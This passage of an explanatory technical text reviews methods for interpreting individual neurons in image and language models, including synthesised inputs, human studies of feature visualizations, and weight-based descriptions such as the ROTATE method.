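The gradient ∂*a*/∂*x* measures how much the activation changes when each number in the input rises slightly, and η sets the size of the step. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1 has the gradient (2, −1) wherever it is active. On the input (3, 1) its activation is 4, and a step with η = 0.1 changes the input to (3.2, 0.9) and raises the activation to 4.5. For a neuron deep in an image network, calculating the gradient requires working back through all the earlier layers to the pixels.

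Without further constraints, the image is mostly noise, made up of fine patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't occur in photographs (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, *Feature Visualization*, 2017). Researchers can suppress these patterns by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or by shifting and rotating the image slightly before each step. They can also use a second model, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic, but then it may be unclear what comes from the neuron and what from the second model.

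Synthesis is claimed to separate what causes a neuron's activation from what merely accompanies it. In photographs, a snout usually comes with the rest of an animal's face, so top examples may not show whether the neuron needs the snout or the rest of the face. A synthetic image only has to contain what raises the activation. In *Feature Visualization*, one neuron's top examples suggest animal faces, but its synthetic image suggests snouts. Another neuron seems to detect baseballs based on its top examples, but its synthetic image shows stripes.

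But synthesis usually produces only a single extreme case. One neuron's synthetic image had eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur seemed a better label. The dataset examples broadly fit that label and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

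### Do synthetic images help people?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two new photographs activates a neuron more. People were right 92% of the time after seeing top examples and 82% after seeing synthetic images. After seeing only one image of either kind, they were right 73% and 65% of the time, respectively.

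This test may favour top examples because the new pictures are also photographs, and people can match photographs by their general appearance without knowing what causes the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then tested people's understanding of causes more directly. They showed people two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square was where it lowered the activation most, and the other was where it lowered it least. People had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, for example, the right choice is the copy with the eyes visible.

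Before choosing, each person saw nine synthetic images, nine photographs, a mixture of the two, or no images. In one version, the photographs were blurred except for the most important patch. People were right 68% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the other kinds, and 60% with no images. Guessing would give 50%. The small lead for synthetic images wasn't statistically significant. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the recruited participants.

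So synthetic images gave people no special insight into causes. Seeing nine top examples didn't help much either, adding only six or seven percentage points to their accuracy. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object hidden was right about 63% of the time. The squares all had the same size and shape, so they may often have covered more than the part that mattered, and a finer test might show a larger benefit.

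Synthetic images also may not reflect a network's normal behaviour. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that the synthetic images showed arbitrary patterns, while performance on photographs hardly changed. They also found that even an unaltered network processes synthetic images very differently from photographs in most of its layers.

### Why synthesis works poorly for text

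A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is no text halfway between the words "green" and "red", as Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a program can adjust those numbers gradually, but the result may not correspond to any token.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) synthesised a one-word input for each of 924 neurons in BERT. Like those in the BERT illusion study, these neurons are not direct outputs of an activation function. The synthetic inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the real word that activated each neuron most. But their average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

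Baeumel and colleagues find that real words reach only about 3% of the possible activation, and conclude that words describe single neurons poorly. That conclusion seems too strong, because in normal use BERT never receives the synthetic inputs that produce higher activations. A label that doesn't cover those inputs could still describe what the neuron does on text. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs may be artificial patterns, like the noise in images optimized without constraints.

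Bäuerle and Wexler tried to find real tokens by starting from a weighted mixture of many tokens and gradually narrowing it to one. In one case, the word "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but its weight became so low that the final choice was among three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. They also found a neuron that responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings. A gradual search works poorly for such a neuron because activation doesn't rise as the search gets closer to the right word.

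Another approach is to search among real tokens from the start. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, look for a short text with a high value of

activation − λ · (average surprise per token)

where surprise is low if a language model finds each token likely after the ones before it. A larger λ gives more natural text. The program uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each token, tries many single replacements, keeps the best texts and repeats this 300 times.

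One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example". Using the search, Thompson and colleagues found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and especially strongly to odd combinations such as "ie for example". They compared the synthetic texts from the search with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of real text. At similar fluency, the synthetic texts produced activations that were higher by 1 to 1.5. A dataset would have to be very large to contain many of these phrases.

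The search isn't reliable, though. In 60 runs from different random starting texts, the highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron also responds to many other things at activations below about 5, and a search for the maximum is as likely to miss them as a list of top examples is.

Synthesis also needs a separate run for each neuron, whereas one pass through a dataset covers all of them. A run took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one GPU. Pythia-12B has a width of 5,120, which gives roughly 780,000 neurons by the earlier formula, so one run per neuron would take about 43,000 GPU hours. The method therefore makes most sense for a few neurons that someone already has a reason to study.

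### Reading weights as words

The weights determine how a neuron responds to any input, including inputs that no dataset contains, so Olah started from the parameters. A reader can't interpret a list of 4,096 weights directly, so researchers compare it with the lists of numbers that the model uses for the tokens in its vocabulary.

The matrix that scores the next token has one list of numbers for each token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues multiplied this matrix by output weights, and the same multiplication works for input weights. If the list for "until" is (1, 0) and the list for "horse" is (0, 1), a neuron with input weights (3, −1) has a score of 3 for "until" and −1 for "horse". It therefore activates more when the residual stream points towards "until".

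This comparison only works if the residual stream represents words in the same directions as the unembedding matrix does. In Llama 3.1, the match is best in the middle and late layers. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score the next token, so the comparison makes sense in early layers too.

A polysemantic neuron causes the same trouble here as in top examples, because its weights mix several meanings and the highest-scoring tokens may have little in common. Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate the meanings with a measure called kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have scores close together:

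kurtosis = average of ((*z* − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here *z* is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 have a score of 10 and the others 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If 500 of the 1,000 have a score of 10 and the others 0, it is −2.

There is some evidence that high kurtosis indicates a single meaning. Earlier researchers had picked out neurons that strongly promote one concept. The typical neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

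The method, called ROTATE, looks for high-kurtosis directions close to a neuron's weights:

1. **Find a direction.** Start from the list of weights *w* and search for a list *v* of the same length with a high kurtosis, while penalising any *v* that points too far away from *w*.
2. **Block its tokens.** Save *v* as a "channel" and exclude the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search has to find something else.
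3. **Repeat.** Do this 50 times for each list of weights. Together, the channels then reproduce nearly all of *w*.
4. **Label the channels.** Give a language model each channel's top 50 tokens and up to five texts that activate it strongly, and ask for a short description.
5. **Merge the labels.** Combine the labels of 25 channels from each of the neuron's two lists of input weights into descriptions of at most 50 words, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

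The first three steps need no text, but the fourth uses examples from a sample of 2 million tokens, so the final descriptions depend on data.

In a sample from Gemma 2, 97% of the channels' top tokens ranked outside the top 200 for the neuron's original weights, so the channels do more than regroup the neuron's own top tokens. The method may be revealing hidden meanings, or it may be finding patterns in the vocabulary that have little to do with the neuron.

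Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel at a time from a neuron's weights. The neuron's activation fell close to zero on texts that best matched the removed channel and hardly changed on other texts. They also had a language model write 40 sentences to fit each channel's label and 40 unrelated ones. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the neuron activated significantly more on the fitting sentences for 71% of channels. The figure was 58% in another layer and just under half in Gemma 2, compared with 17% to 25% expected by chance. The channels clearly contribute to the neuron's activation, but many of their labels fail this fairly easy test.

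### Weights against top examples

Avrahamy and colleagues compared their merged descriptions with Transluce's labels and with mixed labels, which a language model wrote from 20 top examples and the tokens that best match the neuron's weights. A language model judge was given a text that activates the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the descriptions, and counted it as a tie if the answers differed.

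The weight-based descriptions did better than both alternatives on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, but nearly tied with the mixed labels on the top 100 texts from the same source.

The comparison probably favours the weight-based descriptions, because the judge saw only texts that activate the neuron and was told not to penalise a description for covering extra themes. A long list of themes can therefore win without being precise. In one case, the activating text was computer code, and both descriptions were mainly about sleep. The weight-based one won, and its long list of other themes included code that filters arrays. A fairer test would include texts that fit a description but don't activate the neuron.

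The cases where weight-based descriptions lost show where top examples are better. One neuron activated on "poem" in a text about English prose poems. Transluce's label mentioned poetic forms, while the weight-based description listed code, technical documentation, parts of words, Slavic languages and coupons. For another neuron, the top examples pointed to code for controlling media players, but the weight-based description referred only generally to organising and processing data.

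The method needs no text, but it still takes considerable compute. Finding the channels takes about 6.7 GPU hours for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 214 for all 32 layers. Another timing in the same paper, 11 minutes per channel for 5,000 neurons, implies about four times as much. By the earlier estimate, running the model on a billion tokens takes 36 GPU hours on an older type of GPU. The compute needed to find channels grows with the number of neurons and the length of their weight lists, but not with the size of a dataset.

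### What the weights leave out

A neuron's weights show what would activate it but not how often that happens. If a neuron has equally large weights for two features, the weights don't show whether one is a thousand times as common as the other in real text. The activation also depends on how strongly earlier layers write each feature into the residual stream, which the neuron's own weights don't show.

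The weights also don't show which earlier tokens matter. If a neuron's input weights match "until", the word may be in the text, or the model may be expecting it next. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies a model in which most weights are zero, which should make the remaining ones easier to understand. One weight helps the model avoid closing a quotation too early in computer code. Descriptions that could refer only to the current token scored −0.98 at best, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting them refer to the previous eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Even in this study, the researchers learned what the weights do from places in a dataset where those weights matter.

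Some neurons also have functions that don't correspond to words, such as tracking a token's position or adjusting how confident the model is. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find these functions because it looks only for directions that match the vocabulary.

### Using both kinds of evidence

Researchers can use a model's weights to choose which texts to try. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find inputs that activate "dead" features in Gemma 2, which are learned features that no known text had activated. In their tests on the same model, labels based on both top examples and output effects did 6 to 10 percentage points better than the best labels from one source, except that Transluce's labels were slightly better than the combined ones at predicting what activates a neuron. Choosing the best of many attempts from one kind of evidence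 can therefore sometimes make up for the lack of another.

Researchers can also use text to find which of the meanings in a neuron's weights matter in practice. Avrahamy and colleagues matched each strongly activating text to the channel closest to the neuron's input on that text. A language model then picked the right channel's label out of five for 49% to 60% of the texts, compared with 20% by chance. Matching a random sample of activating texts in the same way would roughly show how often each meaning occurs. A channel that never came up might have a rare meaning or one that the neuron never uses.
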